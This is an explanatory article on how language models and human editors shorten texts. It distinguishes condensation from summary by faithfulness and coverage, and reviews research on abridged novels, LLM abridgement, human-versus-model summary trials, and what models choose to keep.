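# Shortening a document without changing its meaning: how language models condense, summarise and drift

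## The difference between condensing a text and summarising it

Shortening a text means producing a version with fewer words that can be used in place of the original. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do this for anyone who asks. Software also uses them to shorten texts that no person will read, such as the history of a long automated task. People's requests tend to be vague. A model may respond to "make this shorter", "tighten this up" and "give me the gist" with a paragraph a third as long as the original, although the people asking can want quite different things.

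A condensation is a shorter version of a text that keeps every claim, qualification and instruction of the source and adds none, while a summary gives only the points its writer judged most important. Someone who wants a contract condensed means to rely on the short version in place of the original, whereas someone who wants it summarised may only be deciding whether to read it. Meaning drift can occur in either, and is any change in what the text says that the person requesting the rewrite did not ask for.

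### Two tests

The difference is easiest to define using entailment. Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is. For example, "112 adults took part" entails "more than 100 people took part", but "the drug may have worked" does not entail "the drug worked".

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports everything in the output. Coverage runs the other way: it is the degree to which everything in the source is still present in the output, so that a reader who has only the short text could recover it. Write S for the source and O for the output:

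- faithfulness: S entails every statement in O
- coverage: O entails every statement in S

A condensation must be faithful to its source and keep all of its content, changing only the wording and length. A good summary only has to be faithful. Instructions are neither true nor false, so a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning if the same actions obey it and the same actions break it as before.

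In *Conciseness*, Stahlberg, Kumar and colleagues (2022) similarly define their task as making a sentence "less wordy without changing its meaning, intent or sentiment". They expect the short sentence to be able to replace the long one in running text. They also give an example of a rewrite that has full coverage but isn't faithful. They asked LaMDA, a Google dialogue model of the time, to make a sentence about the 1969 song "Helplessly Hoping" more concise, and it returned the whole sentence with an added claim about whom the song was written for.

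Mu and Lim (2022), in *Revision for Concision*, treat the ideal result as a paraphrase with as little wordiness as possible, and they write down how the parts should weigh against one another:

χ = α²(γ − 1) + α(ρ − 1) + (1 − ω)

Here γ stands for grammatical correctness, ρ for completeness of information and ω for the remaining wordiness, each between 0 and 1, while α is a large number. If α is 100, a revision that loses 2% of the information scores below zero even if it has no wasted words. The original cannot score below zero if it is grammatical. On this scale, leaving a wordy sentence alone is better than cutting it and losing a significant amount of information. Mu and Lim thought that only human readers could assign such a score, so the formula is more a statement of priorities than a practical measure.

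### One passage, three shorter versions

Take this invented passage of 45 words:

> In our trial of 112 adults, most of them women over 60, the drug may have lowered blood pressure by about 4 mmHg on average. The trial did not include people with kidney disease. Patients should not change their dose until a doctor has approved the change.

A condensation, in 36 words:

> In our trial of 112 adults, mostly women over 60 and none with kidney disease, the drug may have lowered blood pressure by about 4 mmHg on average. Patients need a doctor's approval before changing dose.

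A summary, in 10:

> In one trial, the drug may have lowered blood pressure.

And a version that has drifted, in 19:

> The drug lowers blood pressure by 4 mmHg in adults. Patients should talk to a doctor about their dose.

| In the original | Condensation | Summary | Drifted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| one trial of 112 adults | kept | "one trial"; size omitted | "adults" in general |
| most were women over 60 | kept | omitted | omitted, so the claim widens |
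| nobody with kidney disease | kept | omitted | omitted, so the claim widens |
| "may have lowered" | kept | kept | "lowers" |
| "about 4 mmHg" | kept | omitted | "4 mmHg" |
| "on average" | kept | omitted | omitted, so the figure seems to hold for everyone |
| no change of dose until a doctor approves | kept, reworded | omitted | "talk to a doctor" |

The condensation has a length ratio of 0.8, meaning it is 80% as long as the source. A strict reader could still object to two differences in wording. "Were not included" suggests that the researchers excluded people with kidney disease on purpose, while "none with kidney disease" would also be true if nobody with the disease had applied. "Need" is also slightly stronger than "should". Neither difference would change what a reader believes about the drug or does about the dose, and a test strict enough to reject them would reject nearly any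 rewording.

The summary omits almost everything, including the only sentence that tells patients what to do, but it is still faithful because it follows from the passage. The drifted version is nearly twice as long as the summary and far less accurate, so brevity alone cannot explain its errors.

The verb has changed in two ways. "May have lowered" contains a hedge, which marks a claim as less than certain, and it reports what happened in one trial. "Lowers" is certain and describes a standing property of the drug. The figure has also become more definite. An average fall of about 4 mmHg is compatible with a rise in some patients, which the new sentence doesn't convey. The scope of the claim, meaning the people and conditions it applies to, has widened from a particular group to adults in general. Finally, a conditional prohibition has become friendly advice, so a patient who doubles the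 dose on Monday and mentions it to a doctor on Friday has followed the new text but violated the original.

Omissions do much more damage in the drifted version than in the summary, where they do none, because they make the remaining statement stronger than the original. Cutting "of 112 adults" from "in our trial of 112 adults" leaves a weaker statement, which the original still implies. Cutting the make-up of the group from a claim about whom the drug helps leaves a stronger statement, which now covers people the trial never examined. Removing a hedge such as "may" also nearly always strengthens the claim, so a writer who only deletes words can end up asserting something new.

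### Abridgement, simplification and other relatives

An abridgement is a shortened version of a whole work that keeps most of its wording and style. *ABLIT* (Roemmele, Shaffer and colleagues, 2023) treats an abridgement as an alternative version of the text, and a summary as closer to a description of it. Emma Laybourn, who abridged the novels used in the paper to between half and two-thirds of their length, tells her readers "These are not summaries". They are not condensations either, because they lack coverage: whole sentences are cut, along with the events in them. Their faithfulness is high because nearly all of their words come from the original.

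Simplification replaces difficult words and constructions with easier ones. It is meant to preserve the content, whether or not the text gets shorter. Stahlberg and colleagues give the example of "to portray" becoming "to describe very vividly". In practice, simplification programs cut content anyway. One that they ran for comparison dropped the ranking from a sentence calling the NLA Tower "Britain's 88th tallest tower".

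Sentence compression was for years the main research problem in this area. *On the Limits of Sentence Compression by Deletion* (Marsi, Krahmer and colleagues, 2010) describes it as summarising a single sentence by removing information from it, so the aim was not coverage. Most programs of the period could only delete words. Marsi and colleagues compared 5,233 sentences from Dutch television news with the shorter subtitles that viewers saw. Deletion alone accounted for 16% of the subtitles, although they estimated that it could have produced an equally short equivalent in about 55% of cases. In one example, the newsreader described a geriatric patient who unknowingly carried an exceptional number of larvae and caused them to spread widely. The subtitle shortened this to a geriatric patient with larvae causing the spread, which is faithful but omits "unknowingly".

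Napoles, Callison-Burch and colleagues, in *Paraphrastic Sentence Compression with a Character-based Metric*, observed that the field used one name for two tasks. One was to cut a sentence to fit a stated maximum length. The other was to "tighten" it by removing unnecessary words, which is condensing applied to a single sentence.

The two standard types of summary are extractive, which copies sentences or phrases from the source, and abstractive, which puts the content into new sentences. Both leave out some of the source's content by design. Copying makes it easier to stay faithful to the source but doesn't guarantee it. For example, "Patients should not change their dose" appears word for word in the passage about the drug trial, but as an extract it would forbid something the passage allows. An abstractive summary doesn't keep the original wording, so a reader has to check each new sentence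 against the source.

### Why condensation has a floor

Condensing removes only redundant words, those whose content a reader can recover from the words that remain. In the trial passage, the final "the change" repeats a change already mentioned, and "most of them" means the same as "mostly", but "kidney" repeats nothing and has to stay. Once the redundant words are gone, any further cut removes a claim or a qualification, and the result is no longer a condensation. How far a text can be condensed therefore depends on how densely the author wrote it.

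Human editors condense some texts much more than others. Mu and Lim collected 536 wordy sentences from university and college writing centres, each with a tutor's revision. The revisions cut the average length from 15.32 words to 9.86, or about 0.64 of the original. For example, "She fell down due to the fact that she hurried" becomes "She fell because she hurried", which is half as long and means the same. But tutors choose such sentences because they are wordy. Stahlberg and colleagues took 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Annotators who could make only small changes reduced them to 0.89 of their original length, and those told to achieve "maximum conciseness", with freedom to restructure, reached 0.85. The two projects also differed in their instructions and editors, but the most likely reason for the gap is that ordinary encyclopaedic prose has much less padding than sentences chosen to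 illustrate it.

Even 0.85 is probably too low for a true condensation of those sentences. The annotators were careful, worked on one sentence at a time and had instructions to preserve the meaning, but in one published example an annotator changed "Approximately 50% of viewers" to "50% of viewers". In another source sentence, the Keetoowahs, a Cherokee society, sided with the North in the American Civil War "almost without exception", and both human versions leave out the exceptions. Stahlberg and colleagues acknowledge that both people and programs sometimes lost a little information that seemed irrelevant.

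Napoles and colleagues got a similar figure with a stricter method. They generated possible paraphrases for 20 newspaper sentences, kept only the substitutions that all three judges accepted, and chose the shortest combination. This shortened the sentences to 90% of their original length in characters. In a separate experiment, a program chose the paraphrases itself, and the shorter sentences lost more meaning. Readers rated how well the meaning was preserved at 3.7 out of 5 when the sentences were 97% of their original length, and at 2.9 when they were 82%. Deleting words to reach the same lengths preserved meaning better, but its rating also fell, from 4.0 to 3.5.

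### Lossless and lossy compression

Lossless compression, as in a ZIP archive, makes a file smaller while letting a computer restore the original exactly. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, permanently discards some detail. Condensing a text is lossy for its wording but should be lossless for its meaning, whereas summarising is lossy for both.

Lossless compression shrinks predictable text the most, because it assigns short codes to likely continuations and long codes to unlikely ones. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) report in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that gzip reduces most text to about a third of its size, and that compressors using a language model's predictions reduce Wikipedia articles to about a tenth. Compressed size is therefore a rough measure of how much of a text a reader could not have guessed.

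Rinberg and colleagues applied this measure to shortened text. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, solve problems from a school mathematics competition. The model then rewrote each solution as succinctly as possible, keeping enough for someone to infer the answer. A typical solution fell from about 2,100 characters to about 590. The coder reduced the long version to about 5.3% of its size, but the short version only to about 9.5%. Each character was harder to predict because the rewriting removed phrases such as "Step 1:" and "Therefore" and left variable names and equations.

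Multiplying length by compression ratio gives a rough measure of unpredictable content, about 111 units for the original solution and 56 for the rewrite. Rinberg and colleagues put the drop at roughly 40%, but it is about half by their own figures. So the model removed 72% of the characters but only about 50% of the unpredictable content. Some of that 50% was surely phrasing, since a choice between "therefore" and "hence" also takes some information to encode. Some of it may have been mathematics. The quality check can't rule this out, because it tested coverage with a single question: Rinberg and colleagues hid the final answer before the rewrite and then had the model derive it from the short version. A student who wanted to learn the method might still find a step missing, and they grant that a human reader could find the short version harder to follow.

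There is also a theorem behind the floor. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt a classic result about lossy compression. Let D be the average distortion that a user will tolerate, on whatever scale of dissimilarity between text and summary the user has chosen. They define

R(D) = min I(S; T | length of T) / L

where T is the text, S is now the summary, and L is the average length of a text. I is mutual information, the amount that the summary reveals about the text beyond its length. The minimum runs over all summarisers whose average distortion stays within D. Arda and Yener prove that no method which always shortens to a fixed length ratio can stay within D if that ratio is below R(D), and that R(D) rises as D falls.

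Their toy example has four equally likely "texts", 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, a short list of permitted summaries, and a penalty for each pairing of text and summary. With up to three symbols, a summariser can summarise every text without penalty. With two symbols the lowest average penalty is 0.25, and with one it is 0.75.

The theorem proves that a floor exists but doesn't give its value for any particular document. It applies to averages over many texts, and for real prose Arda and Yener measured distortion as the distance between numerical representations of the text and its summary, which is very different from counting claims. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) contains a version closer to coverage, which plots the percentage of questions that can no longer be answered from the summary as its length varies.

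### Length targets below the floor

People who ask for a shorter text often name a length, but they seldom know how short the text can get without losing content. *DenMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking the output of language models, includes a typical prompt for rewriting a document in 60% to 70% of its original words without changing the core claims, omitting essential information or adding anything. The target is the same for every document, even though a rambling email has more words to spare than a table of results written out as prose.

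For the trial passage the target works out at 27 to 31 words. That is just possible:

> In our 112-adult trial (mostly women over 60, none with kidney disease), the drug may have lowered blood pressure by about 4 mmHg on average. Dose changes need a doctor's approval.

This has 31 words and loses nothing of substance, though it reads awkwardly. If the prompt is applied again to those 31 words, the target becomes 19 to 21 words, and there is no redundancy left to cut. The model has to drop the participants, the size of the effect, or the instruction about the dose. It must select, whether the request was called condensing or summarising, and the word "essential" in the prompt leaves the selection to the model. The prompt also tells it to remove "unnecessary modifiers", which it could take to include "about" and "on average". The version of the prompt for single sentences lists essential qualifiers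 among the things to preserve, but the version for whole documents does not.

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) deliberately set a length limit far too short to keep every fact. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 111,000-character list of 2,000 facts about how strongly particular drugs act on particular targets, and told it to summarise the list in 3,000 characters. That allows 1.5 characters per fact, against about 55 in the source. When they then asked for specific facts, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly from the summary, replied to the other 60% that it did not have the information, and invented nothing. Forty per cent is surprisingly high for so short a summary, which suggests either that the facts followed patterns or that the questions favoured the facts that were kept. The result was excellent for faithfulness, even though the summary left out most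 of the 2,000 facts.

When the length limit is too tight for condensation, the prompt can still influence what the model selects. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a study of financial analysis, compares two prompts with the same fixed number of bullet points. The plain prompt asks the model to pick the facts it judges most material. The other also asks it to preserve whatever readers need to interpret each fact, such as the relevant comparison, a caveat or a signal that points the other way. In a ten-word summary of the blood-pressure trial, the second prompt would favour keeping "may" over "4 mmHg".

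## Ten novels shortened by a human editor

Abridged novels show how a careful person shortens a text that people will read instead of the original. Emma Laybourn chose ten classics that people often find daunting, from Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy* to George Eliot's *Daniel Deronda*, and offers her abridged versions free online. She aims to make the books easier to read "while keeping the style intact". Roemmele and colleagues used her versions to build AbLit, a dataset of 868 chapters that pairs each original passage with Laybourn's version.

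### Matching the two versions

An abridged novel doesn't show where the cuts are, so Roemmele and colleagues wrote a program to match Laybourn's sentences to the original sentences they came from. It compared groups of up to three original sentences with groups of up to five abridged ones. Each pairing's score was the share of words in the abridged group that also appeared in the original group, minus 0.175 for every sentence beyond the first in the larger group. This penalty stopped the program from pairing long passages when single sentences would do. An original sentence could also be left unpaired. The program then chose the set of pairings with the highest total score for each chapter.

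In *Mansfield Park*, for example, Jane Austen wrote "The letter was not unproductive. It re-established peace and kindness." Laybourn shortened this to "The letter re-established peace and kindness." Austen's second sentence contains four of Laybourn's six words, a score of 0.67. Her two sentences together contain all six, so pairing Laybourn's sentence with both scores higher, at 1 − 0.175 = 0.825. The change is also a condensation, because a letter that restores peace has plainly been productive.

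Five people checked the pairings for the first chapter of each book, 1,126 in all. They accepted a pairing if the original passage expressed the meaning of the abridged one, and otherwise moved sentences until it did. They agreed almost perfectly (0.984, where 1 is complete agreement), and the program's pairings scored 0.967 out of 1 against the corrected set. Comparing sentences with BERT, a language model that represents meaning as numbers, worked slightly worse than counting shared words, which suggests that Laybourn kept much of the original wording. Validators then checked five more chapters of each book in full, and the figures below come from those fifty chapters.

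If validators found new meaning in an abridged passage, they treated it as a sign that a sentence was in the wrong place, so the check did not test Laybourn's accuracy.

### What Laybourn kept and cut

Laybourn cut the fifty chapters from 231,878 words to 143,908, counting punctuation marks as words, for a length ratio of 0.62. The number of sentences fell by 20% and the number of paragraphs by only 3%. She therefore kept the outline of each chapter and did much of her cutting within paragraphs.

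The editor dropped about 16% of the original sentences entirely. These appear in the 17.3% of pairings where an original sentence has no counterpart in the shortened version. If they were of average length, they account for less than half of the missing words. She cut the rest from sentences that she kept in some form, and the average sentence went from about 22 words to 17.

Laybourn removed 42% of the original words. About 94% of the words in the abridged chapters come from the matching passage of the original, and in 55% of the pairings the abridged text contains no new words.

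Laybourn cut function words, such as "the", "of" and "had", at almost the same rate as content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs). Function words and punctuation together make up 58.2% of the originals and 57.9% of what she removed. She mostly took out whole phrases, which contain both kinds of word in the usual proportions, whereas someone taking notes drops the small words and keeps the nouns. She kept names more often than most words, as proper nouns make up 4.4% of the originals but only 3.3% of the removals. Verbs and punctuation marks are overrepresented in her additions, as one would expect from an editor joining what remains of cut sentences.

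She doesn't seem to have worked to a fixed ratio either. In the much larger set of chapters that Roemmele and colleagues used for training, she kept 60% of *Vanity Fair* and 68% of *North and South*.

### A sentence from *Bleak House*

One of the published pairs describes Mr. Guppy, a law clerk in Dickens's novel, touching a window-sill.

| Dickens | Laybourn | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Mr. Guppy sitting on the window-sill" | same | none |
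| "nodding his head and balancing all these possibilities in his mind" | omitted | a gesture and a train of thought disappear |
| "continues thoughtfully to tap it" | "taps it thoughtfully" | he may now be starting to tap |
| "and clasp it, and measure it with his hand" | omitted | two actions disappear |
| "until he hastily draws his hand away" | same | none |

The sentence goes from 38 words to 16, and "taps" is the only word Dickens didn't use. The short version is faithful, but it omits what Guppy was thinking and everything he did except tap.

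The loss matters little in a novel, because readers won't base a decision on how Mr. Guppy touched a window-sill. The same edit to a set of instructions would reduce three actions to one, and the reader would not do the other two. Laybourn had promised an easier read in the author's style rather than a condensation.

Some of her changes do more than cut text. In Anthony Trollope's *Can You Forgive Her?*, a woman who has found a letter in her writing-case asks her maid "quite openly" who put it there. In the abridgement, she "suspected her maid" of doing it. Roemmele and colleagues describe this as interpreting the dialogue. The reading is natural, but asking the maid openly doesn't necessarily mean the woman suspected her. Elsewhere, "my appetite tells me the hour" becomes "I am hungry", and a question asking a boy whether he sees that he is sitting on his book becomes a statement that he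 is.

### The first models trained on her cuts

Roemmele and colleagues also tested whether language models could learn to abridge as Laybourn did. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the results are now mainly of historical interest.

The first task was to predict which words of the original Laybourn had kept. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model that labels text, on passages of different lengths. It did best with about ten sentences at a time, which suggests that whether to cut a phrase depends partly on the surrounding text. At that length, about two-thirds of the words it marked for removal were words Laybourn had removed, but it found only half of her removals. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 0.569, slightly lower than the 0.583 that comes from marking every word for removal.

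The second task was to write the abridgement. The researchers trained BART, a text-generating model, on Laybourn's versions, but it cut too little and left chapters at 79% of their original length. T5, a similar model that they asked for a summary without this training, left 25%. BART was worse at removing the same words as Laybourn than a program that kept a random 60% of the text.

BART also changed what happened in the story. In *Wuthering Heights*, the housekeeper who narrates the scene gets permission to order a dying man's daughter out of doors. Laybourn keeps the permission, but BART's version has only "I ordered her out of doors", so the housekeeper now acts on her own authority. Because nearly every word is still Emily Brontë's, the change would barely affect a word-overlap score.

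These scores count Laybourn's choices as the right answer. AbLit has no second editor's version of the same books, so a model lost marks for cutting a different but equally dispensable sentence. Roemmele and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the habits of abridgers in general from Laybourn's own taste, or from the demands of abridging long British novels of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

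### What larger models do when asked to abridge

By 2024 anyone could ask a chatbot for an abridgement without training a model first. Nikolova-Stoupak, Lejeune and Schaeffer-Lacroix asked four models to abridge Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" in English, French and Bulgarian translations. They reported the results in *Contemporary LLMs and Literary Abridgement* at CLIB 2024, a computational linguistics conference in Bulgaria. The models were ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, Google's Gemini Pro and two smaller ones, Mistral and BgGPT. The prompts asked for an abridged version without defining the term.

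The models' English abridgements were mostly very short. Four published abridgements of "The Ugly Duckling" kept between 6% and 26% of its words, while ChatGPT and Gemini each kept about 4%. Mistral kept 23%, but the researchers discarded most of its other output as too poor to use. They also showed the models an example, an abridgement of "The Little Match Girl" that kept about two-thirds of the original, but ChatGPT still cut "The Ugly Duckling" to 3.5%.

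Splitting the story into three parts and abridging each separately gave better lengths, with ChatGPT keeping 10% of the story and Gemini 7%. But the parts didn't fit together smoothly. In ChatGPT's version, one action happened twice, and the duckling was sometimes "it" and sometimes "he".

The study doesn't support a confident ranking of the models because it relied mainly on one tale, only six people rated the English texts, and those who rated the same text mostly disagreed. Nikolova-Stoupak and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that the texts had few obvious faults, but it could equally come from having so few raters. Some raters also understood the task differently. One criticised a text for resembling a short summary, while another found a text a little too vivid to be a summary. The published versions suggest the same confusion, since "abridged" covers both a children's text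 that keeps 6% of a fairy tale and Laybourn's version, which keeps 62% of a novel. A model asked for an "abridged version" therefore has very little indication of how much to keep.

GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, made the opposite mistake when Chen, Hei and colleagues (2025), in *Classic4Children*, gave it one human example and asked it to adapt a passage of *Journey to the West* for children. It returned what they describe as an overly long translation into modern Chinese. In the passage, a demon questions the monk Tripitaka. The published children's edition leaves out the emperor who sent the monk and adds that the demon snarls and the monk trembles with fear. Chen and colleagues regard both the cut and the additions as good adaptation, because children like short plots and vivid characters.

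Judged as condensation, the human editor's version did worse than GPT-4o's on both tests. GPT-4o kept the emperor and left out the trembling, although it hardly shortened anything. It also made an odd change to what the demon says. In the original, he expected someone important and has found him, but in GPT-4o's version he expected someone powerful and is disappointed.

Chen and colleagues then trained a smaller model on passages from four Chinese classics paired with their children's editions, and report that it outperformed existing models with both human judges and automatic measures. After it had learned from the human examples, they refined it with a score for each output:

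score = 0.3a + 0.4f + 0.3b

Here a rewards a suitable proportion of adverbs and conjunctions, f rewards characters of a suitable frequency, and b rewards brevity. The brevity term is 1 minus the length ratio, so it rises with every cut, even one that removes the point of a scene. No term measures whether the content is preserved. The human editions are the only place the model could have learned what to keep, and they drop content freely.

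GPT-5 may also cut too much. Nikolova-Stoupak, Lejeune and colleagues, in *Automatic Generation of a Graded Reader in Old Church Slavonic*, had it adapt two texts for learners of the earliest written Slavic language. They thought its story of Saint George and the dragon "may be a little too short", with some loss of action. The story had fewer verbs per sentence than any of the professional graded readers they examined at the same level, which supports their view. But this is only one story, in a language for which models have had little training text.

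*Evaluation of automatic simplification of German-language literary texts using large language models* (Khokhlova and Sher, 2026) found that Meta's Llama 3 made literary texts significantly shorter when simplifying them, but did not significantly change their lexical density, roughly the share of content words. Laybourn's cuts did not change it significantly either, but this is weak evidence of careful editing, because deleting every second sentence would probably have the same result.

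BART worked through novels ten sentences at a time, but newer models can take in a whole novel at once. *Attention Flows* (2026) used nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to summarise 150 novels. All nine could take in more than 500,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and the longest novel had about 488,000. A model with that capacity could check a cut in chapter 3 against an event in chapter 40, although writing a summary hardly requires it.

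Researchers still have no agreed way to judge an abridgement. In *Automatic Literary Adaptation*, Nikolova-Stoupak, Lejeune and Schaeffer-Lacroix (2026) reviewed the field and found no unified framework for adapting literature by machine. They say that adaptation, unlike most summarising, is concerned with the reading experience. Human adapters take great liberties for the sake of that experience. Children's versions of *Gulliver's Travels*, for instance, typically turn the satire into an adventure story.

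Nikolova-Stoupak and colleagues propose collecting originals and professional adaptations, then comparing new adaptations with them on measurable features such as readability and figurative language. Most of these features describe how a text is written, so a version of *Wuthering Heights* that omits the housekeeper's permission could still score well. They also suggest giving readers comprehension questions, which would reveal the omission if one of the questions covered it.

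## Summaries that turn out to be shortened copies

*When ChatGPT summarises, it actually does nothing of the kind* (Wierda, 2024) argues that ChatGPT doesn't make the selection people want when they ask for a summary. Gerben Wierda, a Dutch IT architect, compared ChatGPT's summary of a policy paper with his own and found that it had missed proposals in the paper. He wrote that when someone asks ChatGPT for a summary, "it instead shortens the text". Many people quoted the line, though he reworded it in September 2024.

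He reasoned that in a text of forty sentences, only one may make the main point, while the rest lead up to it or follow from it. A writer has to identify that sentence to summarise the text, but can shorten the text by trimming every sentence without knowing what any of them is for.

Suppose an 800-word paper has 40 sentences of equal length. The first 35 cover the history of a town's buses, the next proposes making them free, and the last four give the timetable for doing so. Shrinking every part equally to a total of 80 words leaves about 70 words for the history and two for the proposal. A summary could be a single sentence saying that the town should make its buses free. The shrunken version loses that point and, at a tenth of the length, most of the other content too, so it is neither a summary nor a condensation.

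In his fuller conclusion, Wierda gave another reason a summary can miss the point of a text. A model draws on both the text it is given and what it learned in training. If the training material covered a subject heavily, he argued, that knowledge influences the output more than the text does. A summary of the paper on free buses might then read like a summary of other papers on buses.

### The same complaint in blind tests

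One reader's comparison can't show how often this happens, but assessors at Australia's financial regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had made similar complaints in a blind trial earlier in 2024. Amazon Web Services ran the trial for ASIC using Meta's Llama2-70B. According to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. The prompt specified a focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation. Johnson (2024) reported in *Government test shows humans far outperforming AI because they understand the task* that ASIC staff did the same task from the same instructions.

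Five assessors then scored both sets without being told that a model had written any of them. The staff summaries got 61 points out of 75 and the model's got 35, according to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024). Three assessors said afterwards that they had suspected an AI trial.

Some of the assessors' comments, which appear in interest.co.nz's *The Australian Securities and Investment Commission assessed if GenAI is good at summarising public submissions*, fit Wierda's description well. One assessor called a summary "wordy and pointless – just repeating what was in the submission". Another complained that a summary opened with a minor recommendation about government procurement, which was not what the submission was about. But shortening doesn't explain a case in which the staff summary said there were no references to ASIC, while the model supplied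 analysis that wasn't in the document.

The trial is now dated. It tested one model on five documents, after the testers had spent only a week optimising the model, and Information Age noted that several promising models came out during the trial.

In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger comparison with five models available that spring, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The sources ranged from Chinese web novels to European Union laws. For each of 1,820 sources, three raters ranked one human summary and five model summaries without knowing which was which. They preferred the human summary in between 66% and 90% of its pairings with model summaries. They rated the human summaries more informative and more faithful, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but found those by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. The models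 also followed the order of the source more closely than people did and shortened it less, as one would expect of shortened copies.

Several earlier studies found that people liked model summaries at least as much as human ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that those studies asked only for an overall preference, so fluent writing could hide missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own raters preferred the human summaries overall too. Scoring each summary for content may have made these raters look harder for omissions.

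Another possible objection is that the models had seen the human summaries in training. To check, the researchers had people write 120 new summaries without AI, with up to two hours for each. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness was larger with these new summaries.

### How much the models copy

So on these tests, newer models have not caught up with careful human summarisers. Whether this is because they shorten instead of summarising is a separate question, and wording is the easiest part of it to measure.

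In some review journals, authors add a sentence or so under an important reference to say what it contributed. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 of these notes and paired each with the abstract of the paper it describes. They called the dataset BiomedTLDR, after the internet abbreviation for "too long; didn't read". Five open-weight models, which anyone can download, then summarised the same abstracts, which average 192 words. Each model was first given five human examples, and the prompt included the length of the human summary as a guide.

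| Writer | Average length in words | Words not in the abstract | Three-word sequences not in the abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 25 | 46% | 95% |
| Gemma 3 | 29 | 35% | 90% |
| Llama 4 | 43 | 40% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60 | 33% | 88% |
| gpt-oss | 62 | 39% | 93% |
| Qwen3 | 153 | 38% | 93% |

All five models took more of their vocabulary from the abstract than people did. But around nine in ten of their three-word sequences were new, so they seldom copied whole phrases. People also copy heavily, as Laybourn's abridged novels show.

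Length doesn't explain the gap in vocabulary, because Gemma 3 stayed close to the human length and still used fewer new words. Some of the gap probably arises because the models had only the abstract, whereas the reviewers could have read the whole paper. One reviewer's note on the genome of a gut bacterium mentions 163 related genes, a figure that isn't in the abstract, so better paraphrasing would not have produced it.

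The average lengths for Qwen3 and Llama 4 include some badly flawed outputs, in which Llama 4 repeated itself or Qwen3 printed its reasoning. The prompt may have contributed, because it gave the target as a bare word count straight after the abstract. In one output, Qwen3's printed reasoning switches between treating the number as the length of the abstract and as the length of the summary.

One of the published examples is closer to what Wierda had in mind than any of these percentages. In the abstract, researchers report that DNA damage can put neurons in mice into a state resembling senescence, in which ageing cells permanently stop dividing. The reviewer summarised the study in 14 words as evidence, in living animals, that cells which no longer divide can develop such a state. The gpt-oss summary has 87 words and follows the order of the abstract, giving the finding, then the percentages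 of neurons affected, then the effects of a restricted diet, faulty telomeres and a missing gene. Gemma 3 summarised the same abstract in one 26-word sentence focused on the main finding.

The reviewer also wrote "cells" where the abstract is mostly about neurons. This is acceptable here because neurons are cells and the claim is only that some cells can do this. In other science summaries, a similar change of noun can overgeneralise the findings.

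The models' summaries were harder to read than the abstracts on nearly every readability formula that Lyu and Ke tried, while the human summaries were slightly easier. This suggests that the models packed in detail that people left out.

Lyu and Ke nevertheless conclude that some models match people at picking out the important information, but the evidence for this is thin. On two of the five similarity measures, at least one model came slightly closer to a reviewer's note than a second reviewer's note on the same paper did. The second reviewer came closer on the other three. METEOR, one of the first two, gives most weight to how much of the reference text appears in the output, which favours longer summaries. None of the five measures tests whether a summary includes the main point.

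### What the models choose to keep

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tests selection more directly. The researchers had 13 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, summarise documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words. A model has to drop something at each shorter length, so it keeps what it treats as most important the longest. The researchers wrote questions that most documents of a given kind answer, such as what treatment a clinical trial tested, and measured how much of each answer the summary still supported.

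In summaries of clinical trials, models included the focus of the study and the condition being treated even at 10 words, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly at 100 words or more. If the models only shortened, every topic should disappear at about the same rate as the summaries got shorter. The order of priority hardly changed when the researchers ran the same model again, with a correlation of 0.98 between runs, where 1 would be an identical order. Wierda's claim is therefore too strong as a general description, because these models do select what to keep, and they do so very consistently.

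The models don't select what experts would. Eighteen specialists rated the importance of each question, and on average their ratings correlated only 0.24 with what the models kept. All three physicians gave the statistical results of a trial the top score of 5, but the models' summaries implied a score of 2.5. For discussion sections in astrophysics, the summaries implied a score of 4.6 for the broader context of a study, while the experts gave it 2.4. Two of the experts thought it irrelevant because a specialist would already know it.

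The astrophysicists barely agreed with one another (0.16), so no model could have matched all their ratings. But the match was also weak for meeting transcripts, where the human raters agreed much more (0.60). The specialists also only rated questions, and might have chosen differently if they had written summaries themselves.

These questions had to suit most documents of a given type, so they can't show whether a model picks out the one unusual sentence in a particular document. The steady ranking is compatible with Wierda's point about training. A model that has learned what summaries of trials usually contain may pick out the same things from the next trial, regardless of what its authors thought was new.

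Models may show some of the missing judgement when asked for it directly. When the researchers had GPT-4o rate the questions, its ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.53, compared with 0.25 for its summaries. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect with newer models. Asking the models to list the three to five most important claims before writing cut the human win rate for informativeness from 71% to 66%. That test used only 120 sources, so the difference could be due to chance.

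### The case that this is what models do best

The software developer Laurie Voss took nearly the opposite view to Wierda in January 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Voss's rule of thumb is that if a task turns a large amount of text into a smaller amount, a model is "probably going to be great at it". If the amounts are about equal it will be "so-so", and if the task needs more text than the user supplied, "forget about it". The last part no longer holds up well, since models now write long programs from short instructions. The rationale for the first part is that a model given all the facts has less need to invent any.

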